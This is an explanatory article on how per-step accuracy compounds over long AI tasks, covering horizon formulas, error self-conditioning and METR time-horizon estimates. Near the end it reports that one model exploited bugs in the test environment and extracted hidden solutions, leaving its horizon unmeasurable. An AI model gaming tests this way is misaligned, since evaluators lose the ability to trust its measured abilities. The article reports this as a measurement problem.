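# Reliability beyond 99 percent: what further nines of accuracy make possible

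## What does going from 99 to 99.99 percent per step change?

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users need. Engineers often state it in nines. A server that answers 99 percent of requests correctly has two nines, one that answers 99.9 percent has three, and one that answers 99.99 percent has four. Counting nines suits systems that run often and seldom fail because it emphasizes the remaining failures. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten.

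AI researchers mostly compare language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. A model at 99 percent can gain only one more point, so any further progress will look small. But much of what developers now want from these models takes many steps. An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, may take hundreds of actions in a row to repair a program or settle a customer's complaint, and one wrong action can spoil everything after it. For such work, the last percentage point may matter more than the fifty before it. How much more can be calculated, given some assumptions about how errors behave.

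### One improvement on three scales

A step is the smallest action that someone counts as right or wrong. It can be a word, a line in a calculation, a click or a whole subtask, and the choice affects every number that follows. Several definitions here come from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which language models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Each step in that task is one lookup and one addition. The paper counts a step as right if the model correctly updates the total from its previous value, even if that value was already wrong, so an inherited mistake is not counted again.

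Step accuracy, p, is the chance that a step is right, and the error rate is 1 − p. Each nine cuts the error rate tenfold, so the number of nines is the base-10 logarithm of 1 / (1 − p). Going from 99 to 99.99 percent adds two nines.

Going from 99 to 99.99 percent per step adds 0.99 percentage points to a score capped at 100 percent, but it cuts errors a hundredfold, from one step in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The improvement can also be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a step succeeds. The log-odds rise from 4.60 at 99 percent (odds of 99 to 1) to 9.21 at 99.99 percent (odds of 9,999 to 1). This gain of about 4.6 is about the same as the gain from 50 to 99 percent.

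| Step accuracy | Expected errors in 10,000 steps | Nines | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 100 | 2 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 4 | 9.21 |

Log-odds have no upper limit. Near 100 percent, they rise by almost the same amount with each added nine: 2.40 from the first to the second, 2.31 to the third, and 2.30 to the fourth. In that range, they provide the same information as the count of nines. Log-odds also make sense at lower percentages, since they are zero at 50 percent and negative below it, whereas the count of nines at 50 percent is an odd 0.3.

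Researchers also have a practical reason to use this scale. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of such measures. If the curve is logistic, converting the scores to log-odds turns it into a straight line. The flattening near 100 percent would then come from the shape of the scale, with steady improvement underneath. The paper also compares two developers, one who spends exponentially more on training each year and one who keeps to a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between them shrinks to nothing in the long run on any capped score that rises smoothly with computing power. On an uncapped measure of the same skill, such as the number of nines, the gap may never close.

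The uncapped measure does not suit every user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct within each interval. Her benefit stops at 100 percent, so she has little to gain beyond 99 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. His benefit has no such ceiling, because each reduction in the error rate per step lets the agent string together more steps at the same overall risk.

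### The success of a chain

Call a task a chain if it succeeds only when every one of its steps is right, or when someone or something repairs each wrong step in time. Suppose for now that nobody repairs anything. Suppose also that every step has the same chance p of being right, and that the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next. Then the chance that the first two steps are both right is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and for n steps it is

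P(success) = pⁿ.

The rule is much older than language models. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) traces it to the series system of classical reliability theory, a machine that stops as soon as any part fails. The paper gives the example of a 20-step customer-service task. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 95 to 99 percent raises its probability of completing the task from 0.36 to 0.82.

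With further nines and longer chains the differences grow starker.

| Step accuracy | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the chain, n × (1 − p). For small error rates, pⁿ is very nearly e^(−n(1 − p)), where e is about 2.718. A chain with one expected error succeeds 37 percent of the time, whether it has 100 steps at 99 percent or 10,000 steps at 99.99 percent. A chain with 0.1 expected errors succeeds 90 percent of the time, and one with ten almost never succeeds.

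When failed attempts can be retried, Siraj and Barbati calculate the cost of a completed task by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. To complete a chain of 1,000 steps, a system with 99.99 percent accuracy per step needs 1.1 attempts on average, and a system with 99.9 percent needs 2.7. At 99 percent, it needs about 23,000, and somebody has to be able to recognise the successful one.

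Going from 99 to 99.99 percent accuracy per step mostly helps with tasks of middling length. The success rate on a five-step task rises from 95 to 99.95 percent, a real improvement that many users would hardly notice. At 100,000 steps, a system with either accuracy fails practically always. The gap in success rates is widest at about 460 steps, where the more accurate system completes 95 percent of its tasks and the other completes 1 percent. Users whose tasks take a few hundred or a few thousand steps would go from a system that does not work to one that does.

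### How long a chain can get

The rule also runs in the other direction. Fix the success rate s that a task must reach, and ask how many steps a system can chain before it falls below that rate. This number is the horizon length, H. Setting the success of a chain of H steps equal to s gives pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, and therefore

H = ln s / ln p.

Sinha and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. They round up because they define the horizon as the first step at which accuracy has dropped below s. This gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and a success rate of one half. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), an analysis of how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, rounds the same expression down to 68 because it uses the result as the longest stretch that a person can safely leave unchecked.

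When p is close to 1, ln p is very nearly −(1 − p), and the formula simplifies to

H ≈ −ln s / (1 − p).

For a success rate of one half, −ln s is 0.693, so the approximation gives 69.3 steps at 99 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 from the exact formula. It is less accurate at lower values, giving 3.5 steps at 80 percent when the exact figure is 3.1. At 99 percent and above, horizon length is nearly inversely proportional to the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

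| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

Each row of the table shows how much shorter a task must be when users require a higher success rate. A system that gets 99.99 percent of steps right can attempt nearly 7,000 steps if its users accept failure half the time, but only 100 if they accept failure once in a hundred attempts. The ratio between these two horizons is 69 at every level of per-step accuracy, so a system needs between one and two more nines per step to raise its success rate on the same task from 50 to 99 percent. A figure for the length of task a system "can do" therefore means little without a success rate.

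Solving the formula for the error rate shows how many errors a task allows per step. The limit is approximately −ln s / n, where s is the required probability of success and n is the number of steps. A chain of 1,000 steps that must succeed half the time can have an error rate of at most 0.07 percent per step. If it must succeed 99 times in 100, the limit is 0.001 percent, or five nines of accuracy.

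Horizon length grows hyperbolically with step accuracy, though people often call the growth exponential. Sinha and colleagues use "hyperbolically" in the body of their paper, but their abstract refers to "exponential improvements" in task length from marginal gains in step accuracy. An exponential quantity grows by a fixed factor for each fixed addition to its input. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to step accuracy lengthens the 50 percent horizon from 69 steps to 77 at 99.0 percent, from 346 to 693 at 99.8 percent, and from 630 to 6,931 at 99.89 percent. Sinha and colleagues differentiate the formula to show that, as step accuracy p approaches 1, the gain from a fixed small addition to p grows with the inverse square of the error rate. The horizon grows without limit as p approaches 1, whereas an exponential curve would stay finite there.

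Task length grows exponentially with the number of nines, because each nine multiplies it by ten. It also grows exponentially over time if the error rate falls by a constant factor in each period. Sinha and colleagues apply the formula to growth over time. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If the number of steps doubles each period, step accuracy has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, reaching 99.93 percent after ten doublings. The gains in accuracy shrink towards zero while the length keeps doubling. METR measures length in the working time of a skilled human, so the comparison assumes that a task twice as long has twice as many steps. It shows that task length can keep doubling while accuracy flattens, but it cannot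 show that the accuracy trend caused the doubling.

### Doom and promise from one formula

People have used the same equation for years to argue that language models cannot work. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it in slides for a March 2023 debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He wrote on one slide that autoregressive language models are doomed. An autoregressive model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next. LeCun explained his reasoning in a thread announcing the slides, which is copied on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs are bound to err"). All possible outputs form a tree that branches at each token, and the correct answers form a smaller tree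 inside it. If any one token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

LeCun grants in the thread that training can make e smaller, but argues that it can't remove the problem because any e above zero eventually leads to the same collapse. He concludes that models must stop producing their output token by token. A year later, he repeated the formula in his slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), commenting that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the trade publication PPC Land, he was still presenting the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

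*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the argument as "snowballing error" for prompts with exactly one correct response. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses it as a half-life. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1 percent, about every 700. The error rate per token is LeCun's e, and the half-life is the 50 percent horizon in the table above.

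Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their two simplifying assumptions, constant and independent step accuracy and no self-correction, resemble LeCun's. His expression and theirs are identical if 1 − e is written as p and n is the length of the task. LeCun concludes that long outputs fail, while they conclude that once accuracy is high, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. They estimate that this length begins to rise sharply at about 80 percent accuracy per step. From this they argue that benchmarks made of short questions give an "illusion" of slowing progress. They also make an economic argument. Employers often pay people for their time, and if an agent's value likewise depends on how long a task it can complete, then single-step scores understate the return on further investment.

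The two conclusions are compatible. LeCun fixes the error rate and lets the task grow longer, so the chance of success, pⁿ, goes to zero for any error rate above zero. Sinha and colleagues fix the chance of success and let the error rate fall toward zero, so the task length grows without limit. For any particular task, some level of accuracy short of perfection is enough, but no such level is enough for tasks of every length.

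People still disagree about whether doubling the length of a coherent sequence is a good return for halving the error rate. A supporter of LeCun's view, quoted in the forum essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, complains that halving the error rate, which he considers an outstanding feat, "merely doubles the length of its coherent sequences". Sinha and colleagues would describe the same doubling as the compounding benefit of a barely visible gain. Which view is right depends on how much work it takes to halve the error rate, which the formula doesn't include. Doubling the length would be a meagre return on a decade of work but an excellent one on a few months.

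The scale used to measure capability can also change the conclusion without anyone noticing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* calculates that a person who wants to keep a workflow above a target reliability R must check it every ln R / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. The paper infers that the need for checks falls "only logarithmically with capability" as agents improve. This is correct if capability means p, because the frequency of checks is then proportional to the logarithm of p. But p is already close to its maximum of 1, and the need for checks falls steeply when capability is measured in nines. For a target of 90 percent, the person checks about every 10 steps at 99 percent accuracy, every 100 at 99.9 percent and every 1,050 at 99.99 percent. Over a workflow of 10,000 steps, going from 99 to 99.99 percent reduces the number of checks from about 1,000 to about ten.

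### What the formula takes for granted

Both optimists and pessimists have drawn their conclusions from a model in which every step has the same, independent chance of error. LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the independence of errors from token to token is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Miranda says the algebra is valid, but that it is an open question whether errors in real systems occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be corrected. Each of these conditions can fail, and the failures do not all change the result in the same direction.

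If the error rate rises as a task goes on, a horizon calculated from the accuracy of early steps will be too long. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports such a rise within long agent runs.

Dependence between errors is harder to reason about because its effect depends on its form. A model that is perfect on 99 percent of tasks and wrong at every step of the rest has an average step accuracy of 99 percent. The product rule would give it a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps, but its actual chance is 99 percent because its errors all fall in the same few tasks. In the opposite case, one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, so accuracy measured from a clean start overstates how well the model will do after a mistake. This matters mainly when the task can still be saved after the first mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that assuming independent errors is systematically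 wrong for agents.

A system that caught and corrected nine of every ten errors before they did damage would gain one nine of reliability, even if the model erred as often as before. The main objection from commenters on *Contra LeCun* is that a model that reasons in writing can notice and revise a wrong intermediate answer, so the probability of a correct final answer may go up as the text gets longer.

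LeCun also assumes that each of the n tokens is a chance to fail. But many tokens are articles, punctuation or the predictable ends of phrases. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces his single error rate with two, a higher one for a small number of key tokens and a lower one, close to zero, for the rest. If the correctness of a 1,000-token text depends on 20 tokens, and the model gets each of those right 99 percent of the time and never errs on the others, the text is correct 82 percent of the time. The single-rate formula, with a 1 percent error rate for all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004 percent. The same problem arises for agents, which may make hundreds of clicks of which only a few could do harm. An accuracy of 99 percent "per step" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which steps count, and neither does a horizon calculated from it.

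## Do language models' errors compound as the arithmetic says?

Researchers can check the product rule directly on a task whose steps are easy to count and mark. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, a model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it was given one word and had to reply with the new running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge needed and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so any error was a failure of what Sinha and colleagues call execution, the ability to carry out known instructions. Other researchers had read failures on long, simple tasks as evidence that language models cannot reason, and Sinha and colleagues wanted to know how much execution alone contributed to those failures.

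### A near-perfect first step and a short run

The main experiment used seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count measures its size. The models had to answer without writing out any working. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time. But the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly, dropping below 50 percent within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

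A constant step accuracy of 99 percent would have kept that share above 50 percent for 68 turns. A model with constant accuracy would fall below 50 percent by turn 15 only if it got about 95.5 percent of its steps right or fewer, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step. The accuracy of individual turns declined as the runs went on, so the models failed sooner than the product rule predicts from their first steps.

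Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family, so they did not fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign of the gains diminishing. Most of these models would have scored about the same on a test of the first step alone, so a capped score hid a difference in how long they could work.

The models struggled to combine operations. When they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they were given each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to having to keep track of a changing total while doing something else.

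They also varied the number of words in each turn while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Under the product rule, this should make no difference because accuracy depends only on the total. But Qwen3-32B did worse when the steps were spread over many short turns, and Gemma 3 12B did worst with turns of medium length.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could decline during a run because the model has more text to process at each turn, or because some of that text consists of its own wrong answers. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

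Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Greater model size reduced only the harm from length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased. A possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

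Self-conditioning starts after a model's first error, so it cannot shorten a chain that fails at that error. Only the effect of length can, because it also acts on runs that are still free of errors. Self-conditioning matters when a mistake can still be repaired, or when each entry in a long table has value on its own. It also distorts measurement, because the average accuracy at turn 100 includes runs that have already gone wrong, and a horizon calculated from that average would be too short.

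Later work has found similar behaviour outside the running-sum task. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance dropped by 10 to 42 percent after a model had seen one earlier mistake in the conversation, and by 24 to 62 percent after five. In its test of seven models on difficult multiple-choice questions, more than three-quarters of the wrong choices repeated an error already in the conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in repeated agent runs of the Toolathlon tool-use benchmark, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard route if the previous call had done so, after controlling for model and task. A departure isn't necessarily an error, so this figure isn't an error rate.

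Sinha and colleagues also manually reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out a further limitation of the planted histories. In the running-sum experiment, errors existed only in the record. An agent that books the wrong flight, however, leaves an error both in its log and in the airline's system. Correcting the log does not correct the booking and, as the paper's title indicates, can leave the agent worse off.

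### What removed the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and may weaken the tendency to simply continue the text. The software also removes the working of earlier turns from the history, so the model starts each turn afresh. The working the researchers inspected did not refer to previous answers.

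Other remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models told to write out their working still made more errors when their history contained mistakes. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Rechecking gave the Qwen3 thinking models almost no benefit because they often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes.

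Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well for Gemma 3 12B. It could work because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal, a software engineer at Microsoft AI, found that shortening the history made results worse on other tasks. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. Mittal suggests that an agent with a shortened history loses the support of its own earlier reasoning. Whether shortening the history helps therefore seems to depend on how much of it the task still requires.

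### Thousands of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues then asked how many words a model could sum in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not sum more than six. The leading thinking models of 2025 summed many more. The last column of the table below is calculated from these results with the horizon formula, assuming a constant error rate.

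| Model (2025) | Longest sum at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 99.814% |

These four models would differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point on a test with one addition per question, yet the first can complete a sum 18 times as long as the last can. The implied accuracies are rough, because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 runs per frontier model and because a thinking model may correct some of its own errors during a run.

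A sum also need not be a chain of dependent steps, since a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where each result feeds into the next. No model could multiply even two matrices without working through intermediate steps, but the models again did substantially better with thinking.

In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, models write code for 3D worlds in which each stage has to follow mechanically from the one before. The models of autumn 2026 still scored lower as the number of stages grew. For GPT-6 Astra, and for Claude Fable 5.1 working inside the coding tool Claude Code, the score at 13 steps was about one-fifth of the score on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the software around a model also affects how well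 it handles long sequences. Each stage is far harder than an addition, so these scores are weak evidence of how either model would do on the running sum.

### Predicting long runs from first failures

If errors compound at a constant rate, one number per model should predict its success at every task length. Siraj and Barbati tested this on 15 open-weight (downloadable) models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, the model kept a running total of a customer's order while a tool reported lines to add or remove. In the other, it handled a customer's account by making one tool call per request. About half of these requests referred back to earlier ones, and the tools replied only "ok", so the model had to keep track of the account itself.

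Every model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. The estimate of step accuracy uses only the steps up to and including the first failure in each run, so self-conditioning cannot affect it. It divides the number of steps passed by the number of steps passed plus the number of failures. If a model passes 1,200 of these steps and fails in 12 of its 15 runs, the estimate is 1,200 / 1,212, or 99.0 percent.

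A model's step accuracy is specific to the task and the test conditions. The most reliable model, Qwen3.8 27B, made about one error in 2,000 steps on the order task (more than three nines) and one in 80 on the tools task (fewer than two). The smaller Qwen3 8B reached 99.8 percent on the order task, at which it would have a 50 percent chance of completing about 350 steps without an error, whereas the larger Qwen3-32B had failed within 15 turns on the running sum. The order task states every amount and requires no lookup, and the two experiments used different settings.

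### What failed attempts cost

Siraj and Barbati use these estimates to predict when a more reliable model uses less energy overall. In their example, one model is 95 percent accurate per step and the other is 99 percent accurate, but the less accurate model uses a tenth of the energy per step. On a 20-step task, the less accurate model needs an average of 2.8 attempts per success, while the other needs 1.2. Including failed attempts therefore reduces the less accurate model's energy advantage from tenfold to about fourfold.

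At 60 steps, the less accurate model succeeds in only 4.6 percent of attempts and needs about 22 for each success. The more accurate one succeeds in 55 percent and needs 1.8. The cheaper model now uses about 19 percent more energy per completed task, even though each of its steps still costs a tenth as much. The two are equal at the crossover length

L* = ln c / ln (p₂ / p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the lower and the higher step accuracy, and c is the cost of a step by the more accurate model divided by the cost of a step by the other. With c = 10, the crossover in the example comes at about 56 steps.

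The same formula gives the task length above which a further nine saves money. If each nine makes a step ten times as expensive, going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves money only on tasks longer than about 250 steps, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent only on tasks longer than about 2,600. Users with shorter tasks would do better to retry with the cheaper model, provided they can recognise a successful attempt and a failed one does no harm. The formula also assumes that failed attempts run through all their steps. If they stop at the first error, failures cost less, and tasks must be longer before the further nine saves money.

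Siraj and Barbati observed 88 crossovers in energy use between pairs of models. The formula's prediction fell within the 95 percent interval of the observed crossover in 72 cases. The median difference between the predicted and observed crossovers was nine steps on the order task and four on the tools task. For example, the predicted crossover for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on the order task was 107 steps, and the observed one was 94. Of the 16 misses, eight involved a model with no successful runs left by the predicted length. Four came from pairs with almost equal accuracy, for which a tiny error in either estimate moves the crossover a long way.

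On order tasks of 20 steps, Llama 3.2 3B used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as the largest model. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B.

Retrying does not help when an action cannot be undone. If a task must have a 90 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt, order tasks can be at most about nine steps long for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for Qwen3.8 27B, according to the estimates. On the tools task, no model met the requirement beyond about nine steps. Siraj and Barbati conclude that the designer should then change the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible action.

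The agreement between the predictions and observations is encouraging, but both came from the same runs. It shows that the formula describes these data. Siraj and Barbati have not yet tested the formula on new tasks.

### Where a constant error rate misleads

A formula can predict crossovers well and still give the wrong success rate for a single model. For the most reliable models on the order task, the observed success rate stayed within 10 percentage points of the constant-rate curve. For several mid-sized models, it differed from the curve by 30 to 45 points because their errors came later in the run than a constant rate implies.

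Mittal compared three curves that might describe how success rates fall as tasks get longer, using more than 10,000 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. The curve implied by a constant error rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The best-fitting of the three curves can still be inaccurate, as the tool-use task shows. In that task, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87 percent of the time at eight, and 13 percent at 16. A constant rate fitted to the eight-step result would predict 76 percent at 16. The models were mostly older ones, but the example shows that results on a short test can be a poor guide to performance on a longer task.

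Across Mittal's long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But a hazard rate is the chance of failing given no failure so far, and these averages include steps taken after a first error. Because the agents rarely recovered from such errors, some of the decline may come from runs that had already failed.

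*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a cleaner case of a rising hazard. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to increase a counter, copy and add some values, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for arithmetic and copying stayed roughly level. But the hazard rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 percent in the rest.

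If the early error rate had held, about 47 percent of runs would have reached step 400 without a duplicate error. Only one of 20 did, probably because each step became harder. Late in the ledger, some duplicates repeated codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, and the model also began to report new codes as old ones. The share of misses did not rise for duplicates only five or 40 records apart. The experiment could not separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes to remember.

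Serval also planted a single error by adding 10 to the counter partway through a run. The model never corrected it in any of the 20 runs. Each later update was correct relative to the previous value, so a measure that ignores inherited mistakes would have shown almost no errors, even though every value after the planted error was wrong. When an outside program repeated the true value before each record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. In a different experiment, inserting irrelevant text before each record made the previously faultless counter fail in all 20 runs.

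Results on tasks without a clear chain of steps are harder to interpret. In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of how-to procedures from wikiHow and asked models to restore the order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order for 86.8 percent of two-step procedures but only 33.1 percent of those with nine or more steps. This drop is not clear evidence of compounding, because many procedures have several valid orders. A cook can chop the onions before or after putting the water on to boil, and a longer recipe offers more such choices. A measure of closeness to the reference order fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

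Putting steps in order also differs from a chain because one misplaced step displaces others, and the number of possible orders grows from two for two steps to more than 360,000 for nine. On another task in the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash did better on longer procedures, identifying a planted wrong step in 68.5 percent of four-step procedures and 80.3 percent of those with nine or more steps.

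A constant error rate is therefore a reasonable approximation when every step requires much the same thing and the estimate comes from first failures on the task in question. The assumption is much less safe when extending results from a short test to a longer task, especially if later steps depend on information from much earlier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that success rates at different task lengths cannot alone show whether the error rate is constant, because pooling easy and hard tasks can make the rate appear to fall even if it stays constant within each task. Running the same task many times avoids this problem.

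## How long a task can AI agents finish at 99 percent reliability?

Nobody has directly measured how long a task AI agents can finish at 99 percent reliability. METR reports the length of task that agents complete 50 and 80 percent of the time, so a figure for 99 percent has to be extrapolated. For an agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time, three plausible curves give about 10 minutes, 4 minutes, or 40 seconds. The 10-minute figure assumes that the hazard rate, the agent's chance of failing per minute of work, stays constant. The other two assume that it falls as tasks get longer, with the faster fall giving 40 seconds.

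### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task, normally six times.

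METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, each time the task length doubles:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(T₅₀ / t),

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach 1.39. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average slope β is roughly 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

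A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two-hour figure assumes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code might need much less time. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. By the same reasoning, adding up 2,000 numbers is not a long task in METR's sense, however many steps it takes.

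The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50 and 80 percent horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) notes as a limitation of the method that an agent's 80 percent horizon can fall because the agent has improved on tasks it seldom completes. Success on those hard tasks flattens the fitted curve, which then reaches 80 percent at a shorter task length.

### The longest horizons so far

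Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent. METR warned at the time that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, as well as ones it completes.

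The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. A week before the model's release, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

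Cheating also makes the estimates less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR puts the model's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treats those runs, and considers neither figure reliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50 percent horizon, METR's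 usual headline figure.

METR does not report a horizon at 99 percent, partly because it would need many more tasks. Most would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. The result would also depend heavily on flaws in the suite. If a bug made one short task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent could not do better than 99 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.

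### Three curves from one measurement

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest way to get from 50 to 99 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

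P(success) = 2^(−t / T₅₀).

Under the model, an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two, because a 50 percent chance of finishing each day's work gives a 25 percent chance of finishing both. The horizon at any success rate s is T₅₀ × (ln s / ln 0.5), which is about a third of T₅₀ for 80 percent success and a seventieth for 99 percent.

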